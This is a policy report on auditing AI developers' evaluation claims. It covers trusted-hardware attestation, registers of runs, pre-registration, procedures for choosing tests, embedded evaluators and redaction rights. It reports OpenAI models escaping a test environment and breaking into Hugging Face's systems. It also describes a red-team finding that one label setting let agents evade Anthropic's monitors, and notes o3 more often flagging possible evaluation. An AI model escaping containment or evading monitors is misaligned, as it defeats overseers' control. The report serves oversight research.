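Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask how to divide audits among many people who make different claims. Their examples are applicants for benefits and loans, not AI developers. Each applicant belongs to a category but can claim to belong to one that pays more. An agency announces how likely it is to audit each claim and fines applicants it catches lying. Das and colleagues assume applicants then settle on whichever stable pattern of lying and honesty is worst for the agency.

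They find that auditing slightly too little can greatly reduce the agency's payoff. In one example, the lower claim earns 1, the higher claim earns 2, and the penalty for falsely making the higher claim is 4. If the agency audits higher claims with probability *p*, lying earns 2 − 4*p* on average and honesty earns 1, so honesty earns more when *p* is above 25%. This matches the threshold *G*/(*G* + *F*), with a gain *G* of 1 and a loss *F* of 3. The agency's worst-case payoff is 0.25 when *p* is exactly 25%, and about 1.875 when *p* is just above it. A regulator that is unsure of the threshold should therefore draw somewhat more runs than its best estimate requires.

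A limited budget creates a similar threshold. In this example, if the agency can audit no more than 250 of the 1,000 applicants, it is a stable outcome for every applicant to claim the higher category, however the agency assigns its audits. Higher penalties can make up for fewer audits. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the probability of an audit without changing applicants' incentives.

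The best policies concentrate audits on the highest claims and never audit the lowest, because nobody gains by understating a claim. For AI, a very reassuring safety report is the equivalent of a high claim, at least if it brings faster approval or lighter safeguards. A regulator that oversees several developers would then draw more runs from the ones that report the least danger. Developers with dangerous models have the strongest reason to make such reports, so a developer whose model really is safe would also face more checks, which may seem unfair.

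Das and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions on the penalties, an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after it sees the claims, which supports announcing the rates in advance. But their model assumes that there are too many applicants for any one to affect the overall pattern, and that each audit reveals the truth. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and an opened run may be ambiguous. Das and colleagues leave small groups and imperfect audits to future work.

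### Random selection in AI proposals

Few AI proposals specify a random draw, and most of these apply it to something other than evaluation runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for example, relies on random timing to check training. Its inspectors look for evidence that chips took part in a large training run, and they need more samples as chips and algorithms improve.

Godinot and colleagues' hidden audit comes closer to a random draw from a register of runs. It uses a commit-then-draw procedure, but it samples answers to a set of questions both sides have agreed on, so it wouldn't reveal how often the provider had tested its system beforehand or with what results. Under the EU Code of Practice and China's standard, the tested party draws the random samples itself.

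Other proposals only imply random selection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips have done, and that a verifier rerun part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust. The registry is very close to a register of runs, but their summary of the method doesn't say who would choose the part to rerun, or how. If the data centre's owner chose it, the check could miss any violation.

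*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing system for advanced AI, refers to a "representative sample of all tests" already performed. The regulator it proposes would have full access to the model and could repeat any of the developer's experiments. A representative sample could be drawn at random, but it could also be a set of tests that the developer or an official considers typical. In the second case, a developer with something to hide could present favorable tests as typical.

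The EU's AI Office might be able to try a random draw without a new law. Using the Commission's existing power to request information, it could ask a developer to commit to an index of the evaluation records that the Code already requires, and then request 50 entries that neither the Office nor the developer had chosen.

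## Checking that the register is complete and the results are genuine

A regulator learns little from randomly sampling a register of runs if the developer can invent entries or leave them out. Suppose entry 285 records that a checkpoint scored 22% on a hacking test. The regulator needs to know whether this checkpoint produced that score (authenticity). It also needs to know whether the developer ran the same test on another day, got 60% and never listed it (completeness). Engineers have made much more progress on authenticity than on completeness.

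### Tying a score to a model

A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a developer can hash them like any other file. If the hash from the test matches the hash of the model on sale, the two sets of weights are identical. But a dishonest developer could test one model and report the hash of another, so the verifier needs a hash computed from the weights that ran in the test.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer. The computer's owner can start a program inside it but can't read or change what happens there. The processor uses a secret key it holds to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature on this statement, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key.

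Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that attests to evaluations, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA AI chip. It works roughly as follows:

1. Whoever wants the evaluation sends a request with a new random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old attestation.
2. The processor starts the evaluation software inside the sealed environment and records the software's hash.
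3. The software loads the weights, the test questions and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. It hashes each of them.
4. The software runs the test and hashes the score. The AI chip supplies its own attestation that it is genuine and in its secure mode.
5. The processor signs the random number and all the hashes together.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

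The verifier never sees the weights. The score can be linked to a product only if the product also runs in a trusted environment. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The auditor and the developer each send encrypted material to one trusted environment, which runs the test and publishes the attested result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second environment fetches that result, hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if they don't match the audited weights. The customer gets a signed record connecting the answer to the model and its audit score.

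A hash match proves that two models are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how much they differ, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. This matters because developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also attest to steps such as further training or compression, so a developer could prove how it got from the tested version to the released one. Scher and Thiergart suggest audit trails, which could show that one model derives from another with only a few changes.

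The weights also don't include the filters, instructions and tools around a model. Two products with the same weights can behave very differently, so the attestation has to cover those parts too.

### What the hardware has to withstand

All of this depends on the processor's key staying secret. A developer that extracted the key could sign a statement that a test had been run on the released model when it had been run on a safer one. The verifier also has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

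Developers are unusually well placed to attack the hardware because they may own it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that designers of trusted environments have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. According to SecurityWeek, academic researchers with physical access to a server extracted attestation keys. This also undermines NVIDIA's protection for its AI chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop such attacks. That now looks too optimistic for the Intel and AMD processors they recommend as alternatives to the Amazon system they used.

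A regulator would therefore be safer if the test ran in a data centre that the developer didn't control. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A developer would then have to break every system to forge the result, but breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights or the test questions.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reported that NVIDIA's secure mode worked on only one chip at a time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used it on eight newer chips in one machine. A well-configured model with 229 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) answered prompts only 1.5% to 3% more slowly than without secure mode. Poor configuration could reduce speed by 30% to 40%.

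Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured speed but not security, and tested only one machine. The secure mode blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different machines, so a model too large for one machine would probably have longer delays.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It lets someone prove that a calculation had a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer translates the model into a very large set of equations and runs the test as usual. For each answer, the developer then produces a proof that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave that answer to that question. Checking a proof takes seconds, and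 the weights stay secret.

Producing a proof takes far longer. A language model writes its answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token needs its own proof. The published costs of the different methods show how far apart they are:

| Work | Method | Largest language model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proofs | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |
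| Schnabl and colleagues | Trusted environment on ordinary processors | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of using an AI chip |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Trusted environment with one AI chip | 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 11% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Trusted environment with eight AI chips, no attestation measured | 397 billion parameters | 2% to 11% lower speed |

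An 8-billion-parameter model is 32,000 times as large as the one South and colleagues used. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, which is only a rough guide, proving a single token would take nearly three years. Faster methods have appeared since, but Chantasantitam and colleagues still consider the computation required an obstacle to practical use. South and colleagues suggest that a developer could answer customers immediately and produce a proof only when somebody challenges an answer.

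Schnabl and colleagues say their method costs 21.7 times as much as using an AI chip, but the prices they report are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for their method and $0.12 for the AI chip, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor without the trusted environment. They expected AI chips with a secure mode to reduce the cost greatly. Chantasantitam and colleagues' results support this, although the percentages in those results leave out the cost of the secure mode itself.

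The compression may matter more than the price. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. A similar drop on a test of dangerous abilities would make the full model look safer than it was. The developer could attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but this wouldn't prove the two were equally capable.

### An authentic result can still be a selected one

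South and colleagues describe their proof as showing that a model *exists* that gets the stated score. This would still be true if the developer had tried 30 checkpoints and proved the score of the best one. Trusted hardware has the same limitation. If a developer runs a safeguard test ten times in a trusted environment and the model passes three times, the developer has ten valid attestations but can send the regulator only the three passes. The signatures on those three would be correct, and the regulator could not tell from them that the other seven runs had failed.

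A regulator can close part of this gap if it controls when official runs start. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, each request includes a new random number. If the regulator supplied ten of these numbers and accepted only results that contained one, it would know to expect ten results. The developer could still run a public test privately beforehand and pick its best checkpoint, but this would be much harder with a held-out test encrypted so that only the trusted environment can read it.

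The developer could also switch off the machine or block a bad result from leaving it. Both sets of researchers exclude such obstruction from their security analysis, so the regulator would have to count a missing result as a failure. Even then, the regulator would know only about the official runs, and the developer may have run thousands of its own tests while building the model.

### Tracing runs from other records

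To find missing runs, the regulator needs evidence other than what the developer assembled for the register. A tamper-evident log, such as a chain of regular commitments, makes later changes detectable, but employees who fill it in by hand can still omit a run. The log is more useful if the software that starts each job writes the entry before anyone knows the score and sends the entry's hash to an outside party.

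Financial auditors look for unrecorded purchases by starting with delivery notes and searching the accounts for matching entries. A regulator could do the same by picking evaluation jobs at random from job schedules, cloud bills or records of who loaded a model's weights, then looking for each one in the register. The odds are the same as for draws from the register itself, so 50 picks would probably expose a developer that had left out 2% of its jobs. A developer that wanted to hide a run would have to alter several sets of records consistently, though it could still use a machine that none of them covered.

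### Comparing declared work with the chips' capacity

Compute accounting reduces how much the regulator has to trust the developer's other records. A known number of chips can do only so much work in a month. The developer declares what it used the chips for, and the verifier checks those declarations and compares the total with the chips' capacity. Any shortfall could be undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as a way to show that a data centre hasn't secretly trained a large model, since that would take so much computing that the shortfall would be hard to miss.

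Evaluations are much smaller. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which gives it a capacity of 7.2 million chip-hours. A fairly large evaluation that occupies 100 chips for ten hours uses 1,000 chip-hours, or 0.014% of the total. If the verifier can measure the chips' use to within 1%, its margin of error is 72,000 chip-hours, enough for the developer to hide 72 such evaluations. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran a full general knowledge test on an 8-billion-parameter model in about eight minutes on one chip. The developer could hide more than 500,000 tests of that size within the same margin.

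An accuracy of 1% may also be optimistic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 times as many. The developer might still be honest, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory.

Evaluations also look like ordinary use, since in both cases the model is answering prompts. Several of the methods Scher and Thiergart collect are meant to distinguish training from ordinary use. One limits how fast data can move between groups of chips, which would stop the groups from training a large model together but still let them answer prompts. It would not reveal an evaluation, and a developer could record a hidden one as customer traffic.

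Compute accounting would work better on a small group of chips. Suppose a developer could run versions without refusal training only on a dedicated cluster of 100 chips. The cluster's monthly capacity would be 72,000 chip-hours, so a 1% error would be 720 chip-hours. A missing evaluation of 1,000 chip-hours would exceed that error, but the eight-minute test would still be too small to detect. The verifier would also have to make sure that the weights never left the cluster.

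### Repeating some of the work

A verifier can check a declared run by repeating part of it. For a training run, the developer hands over the run's saved checkpoints and settings, and the verifier repeats short segments to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. For an evaluation, the verifier runs the same test on the same checkpoint. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method for training runs needed another one to five years of development.

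A repeated evaluation won't give exactly the same score unless the developer and regulator control the randomness in the model's answers, but repetition can correct for luck. In the earlier virology example, the model's expected score was just above the warning line, and the developer could get below it by reporting the lowest of ten runs. If the regulator repeated that test ten times, the average would nearly always be above the line, no matter how many runs the developer had hidden.

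Repeating runs can check only the tests and settings that the regulator knows about. If a different prompt had produced a much higher score and the developer had left that run off the register, repeating the listed ones would not reveal the omission.

Inspectors could watch the developer's staff run their tests, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a substitute for secure hardware. They say inspectors would need enough access to be sure which model is running, and that this may be difficult to provide without exposing the developer's secrets. Inspectors would also miss any test that took place while they were away. Scher and Thiergart still consider inspection better than self-reported evaluations, which they say provide "very little confidence" on their own.

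### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six kinds of evidence, or "layers". They wrote for governments that want to check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months, and the paper is a working paper that had not been through formal peer review. An evaluation is usually far smaller than the activities they had in mind, so some of the layers would probably miss it:

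| Layer | Main difficulty | Could it reveal a small missing evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips, which could log what each chip does | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Yes, if the chips log every job |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Only if the evaluation uses several chips |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis | Probably not |
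| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Yes, if someone reports it |
| Staff interviews | People may lie without being caught | Yes, if the interviewer asks about it |
| National intelligence | Hard for third parties to verify | Possibly, but a domestic regulator may not be able to use it |

Baker and colleagues intend each layer to work on its own, with the others as backup. If three independent checks each missed half of all hidden runs, together they would miss only one in eight. But this holds only if the checks fail for different reasons. Power sensors and compute accounting both miss small runs, so using both would add little.

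For evaluations, chip logs look like the most promising technical layer because they would record each job directly instead of inferring it from a shortfall. Baker and colleagues expect that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but they warn that states could probably get around all three technical layers until research advances. Weaker versions of these layers might be enough for AI regulation, because a company has fewer resources than a state and a domestic regulator can enforce its checks with fines.

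### Asking the people who ran the tests

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and they can reveal a hidden evaluation even if it used few chips, because employees can still remember it. An interviewer could ask employees separately which tests they ran on a certain checkpoint, then compare their answers with each other and with the register. The European Commission, which reserves the right to interview staff and has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, could already try this.

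The chance that someone reports a hidden run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 64% if 20 people know, but only about 10% if two do. A developer could therefore make a report less likely by keeping its most sensitive tests within a small, loyal team. Colleagues also influence each other, so the real chance with 20 people could be well below 64%.

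Employees also need to know what counts as an omission. If the register must include every run on every checkpoint, an engineer who finds a run missing knows that something is wrong. But if the developer may leave out "exploratory" runs, the engineer may reasonably assume the missing run was exploratory and not report it.

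## Disclosure agreed between developer and evaluator

An engineer can tell that a run is missing only if somebody wrote down beforehand what the developer had to test and report. A developer and an outside evaluator can write that list together before any results exist. They can also agree that the evaluator will work inside the company and see results as staff produce them. In both cases, neither side makes every choice alone, but they have to negotiate the terms of the agreement. A developer that gives up the choice of tests may regain control through the detailed terms.

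### Plans that come before results

Researchers pre-register a study by filing its methods and planned analysis before they collect data. For an AI evaluation, a useful plan would fix the tests, the checkpoint and settings, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the score that counts as a warning, and when to stop. It would also require the developer to report every planned run, including runs that failed or broke.

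The rule for when to stop running a test is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, a model has an expected score of 33% on the 322-question virology test, and the warning line is 31%. If the developer commits to ten runs and reports their average, that average falls below the line less than 1% of the time. If the developer may stop early, as soon as the average so far is below the line, this happens about 30% of the time, usually on the first run. The developer could still truthfully say that it had averaged all its runs.

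*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol in which a team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, plans the work and registers the plan before running anything. The team can still change the plan but must document and justify each change. This flexibility matters in safety testing because an odd result often calls for an unplanned test. The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams, though Carro and colleagues hope that regulators such as the EU's AI Office might adopt a standard based on it. Two of the ten authors work at the AI Office, but their involvement doesn't make the protocol the office's policy.

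They criticize the largest developers' recent system cards for giving very little information about selection, including why the developer picked its benchmarks and whether the model was also tested on others that the card leaves out.

A plan helps only if someone compares it with the report. Drug companies had filed plans with the FDA, but some failed antidepressant trials still appeared in journals as successes.

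The developer can also run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. It could try 30 prompts in private, pick the most reassuring one, and file a plan to use it. The final report would then match the plan. The best protection is a plan that predates the checkpoint. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* similarly suggests that researchers building statistical models answer a first set of questions before training. A developer that wants to keep its plan confidential can publish a hash of it. Even if the plan predates the checkpoint, the developer may guess the results from an earlier model, though a held-out test makes this harder. The blog post also warns that registering a plan doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right thing, which is equally true of AI evaluations.

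### What a database of published results can't show

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of evaluation results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The database has a field for a link to a pre-registration, but it is empty for every benchmark.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The database fills most of its fields automatically from other sources, but this one probably stays empty until somebody submits a link. The field also belongs to the benchmark, so it might not record a developer's plan to use that benchmark on a particular model. Some people may therefore have made plans that aren't recorded there.

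The database contains only published results, so it can't reveal unreported evaluations. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, says coverage improves as developers and third parties publish. Ghosh and colleagues left out commitments made before a run because they feared that evaluators would ignore a form full of items with no published trace. They want separate pre-registration systems to hold such commitments. A developer that published three of its 30 runs could therefore have a complete entry for each of the three. Ghosh and colleagues warn that people may mistake thorough documentation for a rigorous evaluation.

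On the checklist that accompanies the database, evaluators also state whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, how they dealt with the risk of selective reporting, and whether they made verifiable commitments, such as a hash of a private pre-registration. But these answers are self-reported, and an outsider would need something like a register of runs to check them.

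Outsiders can sometimes expose a flattering score by repeating the test, but few do. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Different settings may explain much of the disagreement, but missing documentation makes it hard to tell.

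### Ten tests and two sides choosing

If the developer and the regulator can't agree on a plan, they can still agree on a procedure for picking the tests. The procedures below are illustrations, not published proposals for AI.

Suppose there are ten tests for one risk, but there is only time to run four. Three of the ten would make the model look dangerous. The developer has already run all ten in private and knows which three. The regulator does not know, so it chooses at random.

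| Procedure | Developer's best move | Chance of running at least one damaging test |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator picks all four | None | 83% |
| The developer names two, then the regulator names two | Name two harmless tests | 64% |
| The regulator names two, then the developer names two | Name two harmless tests | 53% |
| The regulator lists six, and the developer picks four | Pick harmless tests where possible | 17% |
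| Each side strikes out three | Strike the three damaging tests | 0% |
| The developer lists six, and the regulator picks four | List six harmless tests | 0% |

When each side names half the tests, the regulator does better by going second. By then the developer has picked two harmless tests, leaving eight, of which three are damaging. If the regulator picks two of the eight at random, the chance that neither is damaging is 5/8 × 4/7, or 36%. A regulator that recognised one of the damaging tests could name it, and the developer couldn't block the choice.

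Strikes give the developer a veto over as many tests as it has strikes, even though they look just as fair. If the developer had only two strikes and the regulator had four, one damaging test would survive the developer's strikes, but the regulator would accidentally remove it half the time. However, the regulator does see which tests the developer struck, so it knows which results to ask for. A strike doesn't necessarily mean the developer was hiding a bad result, because the test may have been faulty or hazardous.

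When one side lists the tests and the other picks from the list, who writes the list matters more than who picks. A developer that writes the list can leave out every damaging test. If the regulator writes it, the developer has to run a damaging test only when all three tests on the list are among the six damaging ones.

Each procedure leaves six tests unreported, and when the developer gets the selection it wants, those six include all three damaging tests. None of the procedures would reveal an eleventh test that only the developer knew about.

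Most of the harm comes from the developer knowing or guessing the test results when it chooses. If the two sides chose before anyone had run the tests, and the developer couldn't guess the results, every procedure in the table would have the same 83% chance of including a damaging test. Agreeing early therefore matters more than which procedure they use.

Two published designs come close to these procedures. In Godinot and colleagues' audit, both sides agree on the list before a random draw. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the speaker names features for the listener to check.

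### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment doesn't depend on a list of tests. Outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's, and they can follow up whatever they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by researchers at the institute GovAI, sets out the options and recommends a starting point:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
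|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of the developer's internal AI agents, their permissions and security controls, whether models behave as intended, or other areas such as the protection of model weights | At least monitoring, permissions and security controls, and model behaviour |
| Timing | One-off, scheduled, after set events, unannounced, or continuous | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
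| Access | Systems, staff and documents | The same as comparable employees, with a stated reason for any refusal |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Escalation | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | The safety employee, then the board, with a government route to follow |

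The timing of a review determines how much the developer can select. A one-off review is the easiest to arrange, but according to the paper, developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect good findings. Scheduled reviews take away that choice but give staff time to tidy up their documents before the evaluators arrive. Reviews can also follow predefined events, such as a large gain in a model's abilities or the failure of a safeguard. Often only the developer can see that such an event has happened, so the evaluators rely on the developer to tell them.

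For an unannounced visit, the developer knows that evaluators may come during an agreed period, but not on which day. Nuclear inspectors and food hygiene officers already make such visits. Evaluators who arrive unannounced are more likely to see normal conditions, but the visits are harder to arrange when evaluators need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and developers are less likely to accept them voluntarily. Surprise also adds little when the developer can't easily change the evidence in advance, as with a register of runs that it has already committed to.

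The paper favors stationing evaluators on site permanently. The United States stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who are always there can see a test result before anyone decides whether to report it. They may also grow friendly with the staff they are checking, so the paper suggests having off-site colleagues review their findings.

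Employee-like access would be most useful for checking which checkpoints a developer has reported on. Evaluators could read the developer's own results across a training run and look for a worrying tendency that rises and then suddenly disappears, which a test of the final checkpoint might miss. Tendencies can change a lot within one stage of training. During one stage for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators can also compare documents with what staff tell them and what they see in the systems, which makes omissions easier to spot. Staff may respond by watching what they say or moving sensitive discussions elsewhere.

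The paper's evidence comes mostly from other industries and two short pilots. According to the paper, no known trial has had embedded evaluators assess the permissions and security controls of internal agents, one of the three areas it recommends covering.

When assessments are voluntary, the developer also decides whether to take part. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, and a court may later demand their records. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Developers that refuse to host evaluators avoid both risks, so the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

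### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR carried out the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past only some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents for harmful behaviour. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an Anthropic employee started the project, and Anthropic had made no commitment to repeat it.

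One finding was that the software monitored only activity it had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent could change its label with a single setting and avoid the monitors altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a reviewer with only a questionnaire would probably have missed it. Anthropic could have reported an excellent detection rate for bad behaviour that excluded all the unmonitored activity.

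The conclusion also depended on how much of the researcher's work the monitors covered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent would normally do such planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. Reporting only one of these findings would have been accurate but misleading.

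The second pilot followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate how the models had behaved. The investigation was limited to this one event, which the public already knew about, and didn't cover OpenAI's internal testing in general.

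The evaluators had to work largely with what OpenAI gave them, because they couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They asked how the datasets had been constructed and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which extended the investigation from the planned two days to six. The evaluators still had too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

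The evaluators' request for more transcripts slightly strengthens the case for embedded work. They noticed a gap in the evidence and could ask about it while still investigating, whereas a regulator with a finished report might not have known there was a gap. But six days was not enough time to establish that the second set of transcripts was complete.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. In the published report, the evaluators give their judgement of how much the redactions matter, but readers have no guarantee that OpenAI would have left a damaging finding unredacted.

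### What METR's redaction statement means

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on the Anthropic pilot and on information from four companies. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR and the companies settled what to disclose in several steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
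2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could therefore withhold facts, but they couldn't block METR's conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with METR over GPT-5.6 Sol had given the company more control.

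METR states at the top of the report that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR had seen the evidence, so a reader who trusts METR can infer that no redacted fact would have overturned those conclusions. A company couldn't have removed the decisive facts without METR either noting the removal or making a false statement.

The statement is consistent with substantial redactions. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it marked redactions only where it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The statement also covers only the question METR asked, which was about the risk of runaway agents. Details with little bearing on that risk might be very important to someone worried about biological weapons.

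A regulator interested in one company learns even less, because the companies could ask METR to anonymise information about them and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR also objected to redactions only for fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The most serious gap is that any company could have left silently before it approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, METR could still have published a report on four companies in which every sentence was true. METR reports no such departure in its summary, but a reader can't rule one out. METR could close this gap by naming the participants at the start, so that any company that left would have to explain why.

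METR itself says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### How narrow a redaction right can be

An agreed redaction right lets the developer remove material from a report before publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed limiting it to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

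This is much narrower than the right OpenAI had after the Hugging Face incident. But "commercially sensitive" is a broad category that often includes bad news about a product, so someone has to decide whether the company is protecting a secret or its reputation. For example, if an evaluator found that a safeguard failed against half of all attacks, the company might call that number commercially sensitive because customers would want to know it.

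*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. The developer would publish a response stating which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others. The paper discusses an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would give the developer back most of its power to choose what is disclosed.

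A count of redactions and the reason for each would also help readers, but METR's statement gives neither. California's SB 53 already has a similar rule for developers' own documents. A regulator could also receive the unredacted report in confidence, as the AI Office does with model reports under the EU Code. Officials could then check the embedded evaluators' judgement of what was material for the public.

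### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

A developer that can't choose the tests or edit the findings may still choose the evaluator. Suppose a serious problem exists and three firms are qualified to look for it. The strictest would report it 90% of the time, the second 60% and the most lenient 30%. A developer that knows the firms' habits picks the most lenient, and the public hears of the problem 30% of the time. If a third party assigned a firm at random, the chance would be 60%. If it assigned two of the firms at random and they worked independently, the chance that at least one reported the problem would be 87%.

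Random assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, but it would be harder in AI because qualified evaluators are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 auditing proposal on this shortage. The September paper also suggests that reports summarise the main terms of the evaluators' contract with the developer, including any limits on what the evaluators could see or say. Readers could then give a report less weight if the company had kept more control.

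The paper also draws on minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result. The conditions address a developer's influence over an evaluator, but the developer still decides which evaluator to invite.

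The prospect of a future job can influence evaluators as much as current fees can. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The paper suggests similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and rotating them between reviews so that they don't become too close to one company. Both measures would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. The paper describes excluding everyone with past connections to a developer as impractical, and relies more on disclosure.

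An evaluator may need a developer's goodwill even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR, which credits donors with helping to fund its hiring, says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It says these relationships affected both the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions, and gives the silent exit and its reluctance to challenge redactions as examples.

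METR's candour counts in its favour, and it stands by its conclusions. But its account shows that safeguards against financial conflicts would not address an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. An evaluator that upsets a company may lose access to the next model, even if the company has never paid it. A legal right of access, or appointment by someone other than the developer, would reduce that dependence. A voluntary commitment to long-term access could also help, if the developer couldn't easily end it after a bad report.

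### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of the company's risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The September paper describes only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same promise.

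These commitments were still only promises when the paper appeared, and it advised developers to begin hosting assessments now. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister was still arguing that voluntary promises weren't enough. Neither statement shows whether evaluators had started work at Anthropic or OpenAI, so it remains unconfirmed whether either company had carried out its commitment by December 2026. The two pilots don't fulfil the commitments, because both began before the commitments were made and neither gave evaluators a lasting place in the company.

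A regulator could ask each company who its evaluators are, when they started, who chose them, and whether the company can end their access after an unfavourable report. It could also ask whether the evaluators may read the company's unpublished test results.

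## Who picks the site and the item in arms control

Arms control inspectors face a harder version of the AI regulator's problem, because they inspect sovereign states that may have weapons to hide. Negotiators have argued for decades about who should choose what inspectors see. In most of the regimes below, the state lists its sites or weapons and someone else chooses which ones to inspect.

| Regime | Who picks the site? | Who picks what to examine there? | Warning |
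|---|---|---|---|
| New START (expired February 2026) | The other side, from declared sites | The other side, which picks one missile at a missile base | At least 32 hours, without naming the base |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits to ordinary chemical plants | A weighted random draw | The inspectors, with access managed by the state | At least five days |
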